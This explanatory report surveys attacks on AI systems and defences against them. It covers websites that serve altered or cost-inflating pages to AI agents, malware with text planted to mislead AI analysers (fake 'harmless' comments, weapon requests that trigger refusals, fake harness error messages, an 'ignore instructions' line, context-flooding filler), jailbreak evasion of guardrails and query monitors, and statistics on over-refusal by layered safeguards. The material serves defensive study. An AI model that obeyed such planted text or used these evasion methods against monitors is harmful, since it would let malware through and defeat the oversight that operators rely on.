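Only 5 of the 140 alarms are real. With the controls in place, and at the rates Chen and colleagues measured, the auditor would get about five real alarms and nine false ones. Repeating the test a few days later would leave about four real alarms and one false one. In their study, 90% of the differences for AI names recurred, compared with 5 of the 41 pages where the extra Chrome request had raised a false alarm.

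A comparison run from one address may miss a site that attacks only agents in a particular country. An auditor who suspects such targeting should repeat the comparison with both the browser and the agent in that country.

Repeating the requests also reveals changes in a site's rules. In August, the TIME site refused requests that named GPTBot or ChatGPT-User. By October, the publisher in Chen and colleagues' study was sending its AI version in response to requests under every AI name they tried.

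The last step is to check whether the difference matters. Chen and colleagues had language models answer two questions from each copy, and another model judged whether a user would get materially different information. Two Chrome copies of the same page led to different answers up to 25% of the time, so this comparison needs a baseline too. Shortened pages changed the answers 61 to 78 percentage points more often than that baseline, and replaced pages 31 to 60 points more often.

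People still need to check the results. A language model that sorted the added text marked 177 sites as suspicious, mostly because of block notices and sign-in prompts. The search for typical phrases missed three of the four sites that the researchers confirmed by hand.

### Pages aimed at one model or its running costs

Pages can also use triggers other than a name in the request. *AI Agent Traps* (Franklin, Tomašev and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper that classifies ways to manipulate agents through their surroundings, describes pages that load normally and add harmful content only after the visitor behaves like an agent. A tool that only downloads the page would miss the harmful content. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind study exposes six traps* quotes Franklin as saying that every type of trap has documented proof-of-concept attacks. For cloaking, the evidence in *AI Agent Traps*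 is Zychlinski's demonstration.

Lugoloobi and colleagues point out that a site could show a harmful version of a page to only one model, which it might recognise by its clicks and pauses. They did not build such a site. If one existed, an auditor using a different model could miss the attack.

If a company's agent runs on Model B but its auditor tests with Model A, a malicious site may recognise Model A and send it a harmless page. To find the attack, the auditor has to run the company's actual agent, with the same model and harness, on a realistic task that lasts long enough for the site to recognise the model.

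Alternatively, both models may receive the same text, but only Model B follows the instructions in it. If the auditor judges the page by whether Model A misbehaves, the page will seem safe. The company should therefore inspect the text its agent received and replay it on several models.

Some site operators might only want to waste an AI user's money. Lugoloobi and colleagues suggest that a site could send an expensive model confusing menus, repetitive text or problems that trigger long reasoning, while sending other visitors a normal page. The agent might still finish its task correctly, in which case comparing answers would not reveal the attack.

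Unnecessary content can quickly raise costs because an agent often resends earlier material to the model at every step, as *Bounded Autonomy* (2026) describes. If a page adds 10,000 tokens and the agent takes 30 more steps, the model may process 300,000 extra tokens. At $5 per million tokens, that is $1.50 for one task, though discounts for repeated text would reduce it.

In *Beyond Max Tokens*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) describe an attack that raised the cost of a query by up to 658 times while still letting the task succeed. The attack used a malicious tool server that led the agent through long chains of calls, so the figure may not apply to web pages. An auditor can check websites for the same effect by giving the agent similar tasks on several sites and comparing how many steps and tokens it uses.

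### Whether agents should identify themselves

A site can't send agents a special page unless it recognises them, so one possible defence is for agents to disguise themselves. Zychlinski recommends that they vary their browser details to blend in with human visitors. The server in that attack sends the harmless page to any visitor it can't identify, so an agent can avoid the attack without fully passing as human.

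Others want agents to identify themselves more reliably. With Web Bot Auth, a signature scheme some companies have already adopted, an agent's operator signs each request with a private key. The site checks the signature with the matching public key, which the operator has published.

Chen and colleagues' results support signing requests. They used Anthropic's real fetcher to request 180 pages that had been denied to their imitation of it, and it received 77% of them. Most of these sites apparently rejected the imitation because it couldn't prove it was Anthropic's fetcher, not because they block that fetcher. Anthropic can prove its identity by sending requests from addresses it has published. A small developer may have no such addresses, but it could prove its identity by signing its requests.

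Developers whose AI agents identify themselves honestly are currently at a disadvantage. When Chen and colleagues' software claimed to be Chrome instead of an AI agent, 61% of the refusals disappeared. That gives developers a reason to disguise their agents, and if many did, sites would find it harder to admit the agents they want.

The main objection, from Franklin and colleagues, is that hostile sites could send tailored attacks to agents that had to disclose their identity. Supporters of signing can reply that sites can often recognise even disguised agents, but a signature identifies the operator on the first request, before the site has observed any behaviour.

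Identifying agents in more detail could add to this risk. *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* (Rijo, 2026) reports on a "Hashed User ID" that lets a site act against one account behind a shared agent without blocking everyone else who uses it. If the ID stays the same between visits, a hostile site might use it to recognise one person's agent.

Honest site owners also have reasons to treat agents differently. Some send decoy text to crawlers that copy their work without permission, or trap them in endless generated pages. Others ask for payment, and these requests made up 3.9% of the refusals that Chen and colleagues recorded for AI names. Disguised agents would bypass these measures as well as hostile ones. An auditor who finds a difference therefore has to work out its purpose before accusing the site of an attack.

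A service can also combine signing and disguise. Chen and colleagues recommend that AI search services fetch pages a second time as an ordinary browser and flag any text that appears only in the agent's copy. The agent can sign its main request, while the second comes from an address that the site does not associate with the company. Checking every page this way doubles the number of requests, and the method works poorly on pages that require a login. An operator could make fewer extra requests by checking only before the agent spends money, reveals private information or runs a command that a page suggested.

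## Protecting AI malware analysis from text planted in the sample

Malware can contain text written for the language model that helps analyse it, which is a form of prompt injection. The main evidence comes from Talos, Cisco's security research group. Fetterman (2026), in *Ignore all instructions and read this blog*, traces the technique through four malware families, using 84 samples that Talos collected from January 2025 to July 2026.

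### How a file becomes a verdict

An AI analysis pipeline has four steps. First, a program extracts text from the file. For a script, this text is the source code, including the programmer's comments. For a compiled program, it may be the file's readable strings or a reconstruction of the code. Second, the harness combines this text with a question, such as whether the file is malicious. Third, the language model replies. Fourth, ordinary software converts the reply into a verdict, and the company blocks the file, releases it or passes it to an analyst.

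Older evasion methods, such as encrypting the code or checking for a sandbox, interfere with tools that read or run the program. Planted text interferes with the next step, when the model receives the question and the file's contents as a single sequence of tokens. If the file contains a sentence that looks like an instruction, the model may follow it instead of treating it as evidence about the file.

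Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026), in *The Promptware Kill Chain*, note that researchers first described prompt injection as the language-model version of SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a form that expects a name or a date. Programmers can now reliably prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the typed values to the database separately. Language models have no equivalent. The Slovak security company ESET, in its article *GuardBreaker* (2026), describes them as lacking dependable boundaries between trusted instructions and untrusted content.

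Planted text usually has no effect on the running program, so it helps the attacker only if a language model reads the file. Its presence is evidence that the attacker thinks the target, or a security firm that receives a copy, may use such a model, but it does not show whether any particular company does.

Malware authors usually don't know which model will analyze their sample. In the Talos newsletter *Making sure the checks get printed*, Cadieux (2026) mentions an advanced technique called template spraying, designed to trick specific language models. Chat models use special markers to separate the operator's instructions from other text, and these markers differ between model families. The name suggests that the malware imitates several families' markers at once, so the attacker wouldn't need to identify the model first.

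### What the text is meant to achieve

The simplest planted text is a claim that the file is harmless. FRUITSHELL, the earliest of Talos's four families, is a short script that connects a victim's computer to the attacker and lets the attacker control it. Two comment lines at the top, addressed to AI systems, state that the script only generates prime numbers and needs no analysis. The script contains no code for generating prime numbers, so a model could detect the contradiction by comparing the comments with the code.

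Other malware authors copied the comment. Over the next 15 months, Talos found it word for word in nine more scripts from at least four separate actors. None of these scripts was a version of FRUITSHELL. The comment was easy to copy because FRUITSHELL is publicly available, according to Assured (2025), which summarises a Google report. Some of the scripts that reused the comment were much more sophisticated than the original, so a crude comment does not mean the attacker is unskilled.

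Attackers can also plant text that makes the model refuse to continue. In an attack on a target in Ukraine, ESET found a script from UAC-0099, a Russia-aligned group, with a comment asking for help building a nuclear weapon. A model trained to decline such requests might stop there without assessing the code, which downloads and installs more malware. ESET named the technique GuardBreaker.

The Hades campaign, which spread malicious software packages to programmers, used a longer version. Schneier on Security's *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (2026) quotes a technical analysis of one such file, which opens with a large comment containing fake system instructions and text about nuclear and biological weapons. The malicious code starts after the comment. ESET reports that another prompt from the same broader campaign told any model reading the file to call the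 package clean, so one campaign can combine both approaches.

A third approach is to plant fake errors that suggest the model's own tools have broken down. SentinelLABS's *macOS.Gaslight* (2026) describes a program for Apple computers that steals browser data and passwords and lets an operator run commands. The security firm links the program to North Korea with high confidence. The program contains 38 fake system messages, about 3.5 kilobytes in all, which report expired credentials, full disks, memory shortages and repeated failures. They imitate the formatting that an analysis harness might use to separate its own instructions from the sample. SentinelLABS concludes that the messages are meant to make an AI agent abandon, shorten or refuse the analysis.

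Some planted text targets a single product. According to SentinelLABS, leaked code from the Shai-Hulud malware included a string intended to stop Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, from analysing it. Such a string would make the attack model-selective, since it would probably not affect other companies' models.

### Intent and success

These cases are good evidence that attackers want to mislead AI analysis, but they don't show that any company's scanner was fooled. ESET and SentinelLABS infer the purpose from the text itself. The analysis that Schneier on Security quotes carefully describes the Hades comment as apparently designed for AI tools and lists what it could do in a weak pipeline, but the headline of Ferreira (2026), *Hades malware campaign tricks AI scanners with fake nuclear weapon prompts*, presents the deception as having already happened.

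A low detection rate isn't evidence that the planted text worked either. When SentinelLABS published its report in June 2026, none of the static engines on VirusTotal flagged Gaslight, but this is more likely because the malware was new. Static engines mostly search files for known patterns, so a fake error message shouldn't cause them to miss it. By the time Moonlock published *New Gaslight malware uses prompt injection to evade AI analysis*, 29 vendors detected a sample.

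Direct tests give a better idea of the risk. Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) describes an early Windows sample, apparently unfinished, with an instruction to ignore earlier directions and report no malware. The researchers gave the code to two OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-4.1, and both continued the analysis. This is weak evidence that the technique fails. If each model was tested once, an instruction that works 35% of the time would still fail on both in 42% of such tests.

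Talos measured higher success. Fetterman reports that the best techniques steered the outcome in the attacker's favour in about 35% of test runs. Cadieux's summary applies the same figure to the techniques in general, but if 35% is the rate for the best ones, the average must be lower. The figure also comes from tests, so it doesn't measure how often deployed products release malware because of planted text.

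Prompt injections often transfer poorly between models, so a rate combined across models can also hide one model that the planted text misleads every time, like the bad cell in the identity-document example.

The cause of a 35% rate also determines whether repeating the analysis helps. Repeated runs help if each has an independent chance of being misled, because a company can investigate any file that at least one run calls malicious. If the text misleads the model on the same 35% of files every time, three runs will miss as many files as one.

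An operator can measure how often planted text disrupts their own pipeline. They take 50 malicious files that the pipeline normally catches and make three versions of each: the original, one with planted text, and one with neutral text of the same length in the same place. The neutral version is a control, since extra text might confuse the model even without an instruction. With five runs per version, the test takes 750 runs. The operator should count harmless verdicts, refusals, errors and incomplete analyses separately, because each needs a different fix. With 50 files, a measured rate near 35% has a margin of error of up to about 13 percentage points, so the test can reveal a serious weakness but can't reliably rank two similar models.

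### Can defenders always find the text?

Fetterman argues that planted text must always be plaintext and is therefore always detectable. This is partly right, because text can influence a model only if the model receives it. An operator who saves the model's exact input will always have a copy of the planted text, but recognising it within that input is harder.

Encoding can make planted instructions harder to find. Most strings in Check Point's sample were encrypted, and Gaslight stored two of its scripts in Base64, a common way of writing data as letters and digits. Analysis tools often decode such material automatically. If an attacker put instructions inside an encoded script, a search of the original file would miss them, but the model would receive them after decoding. The operator therefore has to search the text as it enters the model. Even that search may fail if it covers only English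 phrases, because many models can read Base64 and dozens of languages directly.

Wording is a bigger problem. *Introducing CAIRN* (Fetterman, 2026) describes Talos's tool for finding malware that uses or targets AI. One of its filters looks for text explicitly addressed to AI analysis systems. This works well for FRUITSHELL, whose comment names its intended readers, and the nine copies are even easier to find because their wording is identical. But GuardBreaker's comment is phrased as a request for help, and Gaslight's messages resemble an error log. Such a filter could miss both, so an operator needs separate searches for forbidden topics and for imitations of the harness's messages.

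The 84 samples can't show how much planted text such searches miss. Talos found samples by looking for signs of AI use, so its collection probably excludes malware with planted text that its filters didn't recognise. The count is therefore a minimum for the number of samples with planted text in circulation.

Attackers can also add large amounts of filler text to a file. ESET describes a JavaScript package whose main file repeated one short phrase tens of thousands of times before the malicious script, apparently to fill the model's context window, the most text it can process at once. If the phrase took five tokens and appeared 40,000 times, it would use 200,000 tokens. An ordinary search program can still read the whole file, and such repetition is easy to spot because it compresses to almost nothing. Varied filler would compress less and be harder to recognise. With either kind of filler,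 the harness can compare the length of the file with the amount the model received, and record the analysis as incomplete if they differ.

A match alone can't prove an attack, because harmless files can contain similar text. AI applications contain prompts, security researchers publish examples of injections, and some software projects include instructions for coding assistants. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' security research team, deliberately used broad criteria to collect 405 AI-related samples, which ranged from ransomware that used a language model to cryptocurrency miners that only had "ChatGPT" in their filenames.

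Talos's tool deals with this by sorting evidence into three tiers. The first contains basic signs of AI, such as the address of a model provider. The second contains combinations of signs that suggest how the file uses or targets AI, including attempts to evade AI analysis. The third identifies known malware families. A match in the first tier alone is therefore not enough to call a file malicious.

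Very few files contain planted text, so most matches will probably be false alarms, as when an operator replays every input on several models. A match is a good reason to examine a file more closely, but not to block it automatically.

### A refusal recorded as a clean verdict

A refusal can let malware through even though the model never classified it as harmless. For example, a company's mail system might send every attached script to a language model, with a harness that asks the model to set a field named "malicious" to true or false. An attacker could trigger a refusal by starting a script with a comment asking for help with a weapon, followed by code that downloads malware.

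The model declines to help, so its reply has no "malicious" field. The software treats a missing field as false, records the script as harmless and delivers it. It also stores the verdict under the file's hash, a short code computed from its contents, to avoid analysing identical files again. When 40 more copies arrive, the system delivers them without running the model. The log shows 41 clean files and no errors. If the company later trains a detector on its own records, all 41 may enter the training data with the wrong label.

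The software needs separate status and verdict fields. The status field records whether the analysis was complete, refused, failed or cut short. The verdict field stays empty unless the status is "complete". An empty verdict can't release a file, and the system doesn't store it for reuse on later copies of that file.

Treating every refusal as proof of malware would cause a different problem, because models also refuse legitimate security work. Cisco Talos' *Sorry, I can't help with that* describes a "safety penalty", in which increasingly restrictive models hamper teams responding to attacks. Suppose the company receives 10,000 scripts a day and the model refuses to analyse 42 of them, of which 12 are malicious and 30 are harmless. Suppose also that a second check, without a language model, would catch 10 of the 12 and clear all 30 harmless scripts:

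| How the system handles a refusal | Malicious scripts delivered | Harmless scripts blocked | Second checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records it as harmless | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Records it as malicious | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| Holds the script for a second check | 2 | 0 | 42 |

Forty-two extra checks are manageable, but an attacker could send thousands of files that provoke refusals. ESET warns that attackers might trigger human review to cause delays. The second check should therefore start with an automated sandbox, so that people review only the cases it leaves unresolved. A sudden rise in refusals should also trigger an alert.

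### Handling a suspicious sample

The operator should first save the original file and search it for planted text, then prepare a separate copy for the model. Comments don't affect how a script runs, so the pipeline can remove them from that copy. This would remove the planted text in FRUITSHELL, GuardBreaker and the Hades file that Schneier on Security describes. It would not remove the Gaslight messages or the instruction in Check Point's sample, which are part of the program's data. Removing comments is an easy first measure, but it shouldn't be the only one, because attackers can move their text from comments into data.

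The harness should then mark everything from the sample as data. It can put the sample between two markers and tell the model that nothing between them is an instruction. An attacker can learn and imitate fixed markers, as Gaslight shows. Using a new long random marker for each file prevents the attacker from writing a convincing closing marker in advance, but the model may still follow instructions between the markers.

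SentinelLABS advises builders of AI malware analysis tools to be prepared to keep hostile content out of the model entirely. For example, ordinary software could list the functions a program calls and the kinds of file it changes, and send the model only that list. The model would lose useful evidence, such as web addresses and the program's own error messages. A company could use this restricted version for automatic verdicts and let analysts consult the full text.

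The harness should get information about its own condition from the operating system, never from the model's reply. If the reply mentions a full disk or an expired credential, the harness can check whether that is true. A false report is a reason to escalate, because the sample may contain fake messages like Gaslight's.

The model should also have as few permissions as possible. Check Point notes that some analysis setups let a model run commands on the analyst's computer. In such a setup, planted text might influence those commands as well as the verdict. A model that only classifies files does not need internet access, passwords or the ability to run commands. Its verdict alone should not be enough to release a file.

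Malware analysis should also include methods that do not interpret language. Juraj Janosik, who leads ESET's work on AI, lists behavioural analysis, reputation systems and sandboxes among them in *Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware* (Markovic, 2026). He adds that some of these may be cheaper and more reliable than complex AI models. A comment about nuclear weapons does not change what a sandbox records when a script downloads malware.

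These methods also have weaknesses. Apple's built-in protection recognised Gaslight by its hash, which changes if the attacker alters a single byte. MANTLEMAZE, another of Talos's four families, contains planted text and also disables security software on the endpoint by exploiting flawed drivers, which run with the highest privileges. A sandbox that records activity from outside the infected machine is less exposed to this attack.

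Finally, a file that matches a search for planted text should get a higher risk score and further checks, even if the model classifies the file as harmless. Planting text can then lose the attacker more victims than it gains. Suppose malware reaches 1,000 companies, 200 of which let a language model decide whether to block it, and the planted text misleads the model at 35% of those. The attacker gains at most 70 victims. If more than 70 of the other companies catch the file only because they search for planted text, the attacker ends up with fewer victims than without the text.

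## Choosing defences and reporting how well they hold

Planted text calls for its own remedies. Five more general defences apply to detectors of every kind, and each works only under certain conditions:

| Defence | What has to be true for it to work | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Concealing the model | Attackers can't build a good enough substitute | Altered answers, extra computing |
| Rotating or randomising models | Attackers get few tries, and the models miss different inputs | Several models to train and maintain |
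| Combining several models | The models miss different inputs, even when attackers target all of them | More false positives, extra computing |
| Limiting and watching queries | Attackers need many queries, and the operator can link them | False alarms, storage of users' queries |
| Training for robustness | Attackers keep to the kinds of change covered in training | Lower accuracy on ordinary inputs |

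### Concealing the model

A detector can hide much of what identifies it by returning only verdicts, but a chatbot has to return whole answers, so concealing its model means changing them. In *Attacks and Defenses Against LLM Fingerprinting*, Kurian, Holland and Oesch (2025) had a second language model reword each answer, picked at random from a pool of nine small open models that excluded the one that wrote the answer. LLMmap identified the original models in 90 to 100% of attempts before rewording and, depending on the model, in 5 to 45% afterwards.

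The reworded answers stayed close in meaning to the originals, with similarity scores averaging about 0.96 out of 1. But a high score doesn't rule out a changed figure or a missing "not". Rewording also requires the operator to run two models for every answer.

LLMmap's classifier, too, was trained on unaltered answers. An attacker who suspects rewording could retrain it on reworded answers, just as the classifier that identified web agents recovered from random delays after being retrained on data that included them.

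Varying the temperature gives weaker protection against someone watching the network. Pouryousef and colleagues found that it lowered identification from 93.2% to between 75.0% and 88.8%, compared with 10% for guessing.

### Should security depend on a secret?

In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy obtains its whole design, as long as the key stays secret. Designs leak and take years to replace, while a key is easy to change. Under Kerckhoffs's principle, operators of detectors should assume that attackers have the model. The attacks on Chrome's phishing filter and on Cylance support this assumption, because in both cases researchers got the model from software that customers run.

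Supporters of secrecy reply that it can make attacks harder and give defenders more time, even if it doesn't last. The best test of both positions comes from Gmail, which used a Google model called Magika to identify the type of some attachments and send each one to a specialised malware scanner. Google had also published Magika with the same parameters. In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) calculated which bytes to change so that Magika would misidentify a file's type and send it to the wrong scanner. Changing 13 bytes was enough for 90% of files, and the files still worked. With Google's permission, they also got a malicious PDF through Gmail, after removing its file extension and choosing a sample that popular antivirus programs missed.

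They then measured how much secrecy would help. If Google retrained the model from a different random start and kept the result private, an attack that changed 10 bytes would succeed 35% of the time, compared with 90% on the published model. But attackers who trained several substitutes and looked for changes that fooled all of them came close to the original success rate. Hiding which parts of a file the model reads didn't stop attackers with enough substitutes either, and they succeeded over 90% of the time. They could also save computing power by sending probe files to narrow down which parts the model reads.

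A secret key worked much better. Before the model reads a file, the system scrambles each block of 16 bytes using the key and one round of AES, a standard encryption method. More rounds lowered the model's accuracy sharply. An attacker with 512 substitute models, each trained with a different key, had to change 50 bytes to succeed 20% of the time. The scrambling takes less than a microsecond per file, and Google has deployed it in Gmail. The defence doesn't protect against an attacker who steals the key, and attackers who search by querying the real system do better than those who rely on substitutes.

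The defence follows Kerckhoffs's principle fairly closely, since Nasr and colleagues published the method and only the key is secret. However, changing the key means retraining the model, because it learned from bytes scrambled with the old key.

Publishing Magika made the attack easier, but it also let outside researchers study a real system and help fix it.

An operator can find out how much protection secrecy adds by comparing the success rates of attacks built on testers' best substitutes with those of attacks built on the exact model. If the rates are 85% and 90%, secrecy adds little. It is worth keeping if the rates are 20% and 90% and further substitutes don't close the gap.

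How long secrecy protects a detector depends on how fast the operator can replace what is hidden. If testers need six weeks to build a good substitute and the operator can deploy a retrained model every two weeks, attackers will usually be working on an old version, though their attacks may still transfer. If testers need only two days, the same schedule gives almost no protection.

Secrecy may be more effective when attackers have nothing to compare a system with. *Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models* (2026) presents a method for identifying the software and hardware behind a model, and notes that the method needs reference measurements from each candidate system. It may therefore be impossible to identify a company's private set-up this way.

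### Training for robustness

In adversarial training, a developer attacks the model during training and adds the altered inputs to the training data with their correct labels. Nasr and colleagues tried this on Magika. Training against changes of up to 10 bytes lowered accuracy on ordinary files from 99% to 97%, and training against 15 bytes lowered it below 90%.

A drop in accuracy from 99% to 97% triples the errors, so a service that checks a million files a day would misjudge 30,000 of them instead of 10,000. Attackers who changed more bytes than the training covered also still succeeded almost every time. Adversarial training therefore makes most sense when something limits the attacker's changes, as when a forged picture still has to convince a person, but malware authors can often change thousands of bytes without affecting how a program runs.

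### Three detectors, used in three ways

Suppose an operator has three detectors, each with a false-positive rate of 1%. A malicious file has a 90% chance of evading Detector A and a 10% chance of evading each of Detectors B and C.

If the operator picks one detector at random for each submission, the file gets through with probability (0.9 + 0.1 + 0.1) / 3, or 36.7%. The chance that it fails ten times in a row is 0.633¹⁰, or about 1%. If all three detectors have to pass the file and their misses are independent, it gets through with probability 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.9%. But any of the three can now flag a harmless file, so the false-positive rate rises to 1 − 0.99³, or about 3%.

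| Rule | Gets through in one try | Within ten independent tries | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice of one detector | 36.7% | 99% | 1% |
| Majority vote | 17.2% | 85% | 0.03% |
| All three must pass the file | 0.9% | 9% | 3% |

Choosing the detector at random helps most against an attacker who gets only one try. An operator could use a secret key and the file's contents to make the choice, so that resubmitting the same file always gives the same result. An attacker could still trigger a new choice by changing one byte of the file.

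The 0.9% figure depends on the detectors missing different files. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the general formula for two detectors:

P(both miss) = p₁p₂ + ρ · √( p₁(1 − p₁) · p₂(1 − p₂) )

Here p₁ and p₂ are the miss rates, and ρ is the correlation between the misses. If B's and C's misses have a correlation of 0.5, both detectors miss the file with probability 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09, or 5.5%, instead of 1%. The file then gets past all three detectors 5% of the time instead of 0.9%, even if A's misses are independent of the other two's. If B and C always miss the same files, it gets past all three 9% of the time.

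An attack built against all three detectors weakens the result much further, because it raises each detector's miss rate. If the new file evades each detector 90% of the time, it gets past all three 73% of the time, even if the misses are independent. Khan and colleagues showed that such attacks are possible, at least when the attacker has full access. They also found that attacks built on several classifiers transferred better to other classifiers.

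### Rotation in practice

*Morphence-2.0* (2022) argues for rotating models because a model that stays fixed while it answers queries is a prime target for repeated attacks. In *Effectiveness of Moving Target Defenses for Adversarial Attacks in ML-based Malware Detection*, Rashid and Such (2023) tested four defences that rotate or randomise models, including Morphence and *StratDef* (2022), which chooses strategically among different types of model. They used feature lists from Android and Windows programs, and their weakest attacker saw only verdicts.

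That attacker's best substitute-based attacks evaded some of the defences about 96% of the time on Android and 42% on Windows, where the attacker could add features but not remove them. Repeatedly altering a file and resubmitting it worked better on Windows, succeeding 69% of the time on average across all the defences tested. Most defences failed within 150 queries. The attacks changed feature lists rather than working programs, so real malware authors might find them harder to carry out.

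A file that had evaded a defence once usually did so on all 100 further attempts. In the substitute-based tests, only StratDef was less predictable. Files that had evaded it did so again 53 to 95% of the time on average, depending on the dataset. Some of the other defences hardly changed the models they used. One had settled on a single model, and another made new models only when the system was idle.

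Morphence replaced its models after a set number of queries. Rashid and Such could estimate that number by sending one file thousands of times and watching for a changed verdict. An attacker who knew the number could finish an attack before the models changed. Rashid and Such recommend changing models at times that users can't influence, using different types of model, and assuming that the settings will leak.

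In the Windows test, the defence that accepted a file only if every model classified it as benign blocked all the substitute-based attacks. It also had a much higher false-positive rate than most of the other defences.

### Combining safeguards whose mistakes overlap

Alotaibi and Ahmed tested combinations of safeguards on Vicuna-7B, an older open language model, using 100 harmful requests. The seven safeguards included a guardrail, a filter for unnatural text and a system prompt that encourages refusals. Their main attack searched for natural-sounding sentences that would make the model comply, taking each safeguard into account.

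| Protection | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | 74% |
| Best safeguard other than the guardrail | 65% |
| Six safeguards without the guardrail, predicted from separate tests | 47% |
| The same six, attacked together | 57% |
| The guardrail alone | 3% |
| All seven, attacked together | 2% |

The prediction counted a request as successful only if it had beaten every safeguard in separate tests, and it made the combined safeguards look ten percentage points more effective than they were. Adding the six other safeguards to the guardrail changed the success rate by less than one percentage point, a difference that could be due to chance.

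They also made the system much less useful. The model with the guardrail alone refused 26% of 100 harmless prompts, and the full combination refused 83%. The expected rate, based on testing each safeguard separately, was 60%. The combination refused 23 prompts that the model had not refused with any single safeguard, because some safeguards alter the text or instructions that others then process. The prompts were written as harmless counterparts to the harmful ones, so ordinary users would probably see fewer refusals.

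Much of the overlap in what the safeguards missed arose because some requests were easy to get past any of them. The difficulty of each request accounted for 71% of the correlation between safeguards other than the guardrail. Adding a different kind of safeguard may therefore help less than its design suggests. An operator should test attacks against the whole combination of safeguards, and keep a new one only if it stops enough additional attacks to justify its false positives.

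### When many organisations use the same model

Suppose 100 companies each run a detector that a new attack has a 5% chance of evading. If the detectors fail independently, the attack evades about five of them. If all 100 companies run the same detector, the attack usually evades none, but 5% of the time it evades all 100. The average is five in both cases, but sharing a detector makes it much more likely that the attack evades detection at every company. The chance of evasion is also likely to rise above 5%, because an attacker who can reach 100 companies with one attack has reason to spend far more on developing it.

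One advantage of a shared model is that discovering a weakness once can protect everyone who uses it. When Cylance fixed the scoring on its own servers, all its customers benefited. Companies using 100 different detectors would need to find and fix each detector's weaknesses separately.

Guardrails bought from different vendors can still share weaknesses. Young tested ten guardrails from seven organisations and found 291 prompts, a fifth of the total, that at least seven guardrails misjudged. If the guardrails had made mistakes independently at their measured error rates, there would have been only about 140 such prompts. Across all ten guardrails, the error rate was 96.8% on harmful requests framed as ordinary business, though the test included only 28 of these.

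Models can share weaknesses because they were trained on the same data or built from the same base model. Two guardrails with different names may be fine-tuned versions of one public model. An operator should ask vendors which base model and training data they used, then run the same attacks on each candidate and count the attacks that more than one of them misses. If there are many, a sandbox or a fixed rule may add more protection than another language model.

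### Limiting and watching queries

Limits on the number and length of queries are easy to deploy, and *Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models* recommends them as the defence that affects ordinary users least. But they do little to stop an attacker who can identify a model with few queries. Kurian and colleagues used an automated search to choose three queries that, 93.9% of the time, identified the right model out of nine. Limits work better against attacks that need hundreds of queries, unless the attacker can open more accounts. If each account is limited to 20 queries a day, an attacker with eight accounts can send 160, enough to evade most of the defences that Rashid and Such tested.

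Operators can also look for suspicious sequences of queries. An attacker searching for a successful evasion usually sends many slightly different versions of one input, so *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) proposed keeping a history of queries and flagging similar ones. The paper also described query blinding, which gets around this defence by transforming each query to disguise the similarity.

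Later attacks use the defence's responses. *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (2023) presents OARS, a method that outperformed standard attacks and query blinding on four monitoring systems. *The Adaptive Arms Race* (2023) explains that OARS uses rejections to work out how different its queries must be from one another. An operator might therefore do better to record suspicious sequences quietly and investigate the account than to block each similar query at once.

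Monitoring also flags harmless users. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) gives the example of a security camera, whose still images are nearly identical. A stricter similarity threshold catches more attacks but also flags more harmless users. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) derives upper limits on how many attacks a large class of such systems can detect at a given false-positive rate.

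Monitoring is harder with language models because attackers can reword a request completely, so the monitoring system has to compare meanings. It also has to compare queries from all users, since attackers can spread them over many accounts. *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking* (2026) concludes that grouping similar queries won't stop attackers from refining jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model ignore its safety training.

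Query monitoring can't detect an attack that someone develops on a substitute model and sends once, or queries to a model that runs on the attacker's own computer. An operator should therefore check how well substitute-based attacks work before investing in monitoring.

### Testing against attackers who adapt

A defence that stops the attack it was designed for may fail against others. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's study, the filter for unnatural text blocked every prompt that ended in a computer-generated string of characters, but none of the 100 prompts that a second attack had built from natural sentences. The guardrail did well against both, but a third attack, in which a language model rewrote its own prompts, got past it 19% of the time.

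In an adaptive evaluation, the attacker gets a description of the defence and can change their method. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) found that stronger adaptive attacks bypass defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections.

How a tester adapts an attack depends on the defence. If a detector adds random noise to its scores, the tester can send the same input repeatedly and average the results. Averaging 25 scores reduces independent noise to a fifth of its original size. If the operator rewords answers, the tester retrains the identification classifier on reworded answers. If the operator combines detectors, the tester searches for inputs that get past all of them.

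Testing a defence with one adaptive attack is rarely enough, because the attack may fail for reasons unrelated to the defence. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) proposes a defence that distorts scores in a consistent direction. It tests the defence with two adaptive attacks and reports the more successful one. Testers should also run each attack with the defence switched off, because if an attack fails even then, its failure is not evidence that the defence works.

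If a defence relies on a secret, the operator should test it twice, once with the secret hidden and once with it disclosed. The difference between the two results shows how much protection a leak would remove.

### A report that shows the worst case

The results belong in a grid with a row for each model and a column for each environment. Here is an invented example for the company that screens identity documents, using forgeries that adaptive testers altered:

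| | Website: forgeries missed | Website: false positives | Phone app: forgeries missed | Phone app: false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 3% | 1.0% | 5% | 1.1% |
| Model B | 4% | 0.9% | 88% | 1.0% |

**Average missed: 25%. Worst cell: 88% (Model B, phone app).**

The company should report both numbers, because an attacker who discovers the weak combination will use it every time. With many cells, one may look bad by chance, so the testers should retest the worst cell with new forgeries before publishing its result. If the detector catches all 200 forgeries in a cell, the true miss rate could still be as high as 1.5%.

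The grid needs a record of how the testers produced it:

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Attacker's knowledge | Both models' designs and all defences, but not the secret key; repeated with the key disclosed |
| Number of tries | Up to 100 queries per forgery, spread over ten accounts |
| Attacks | Three adaptive methods, with the most successful one reported for each cell |
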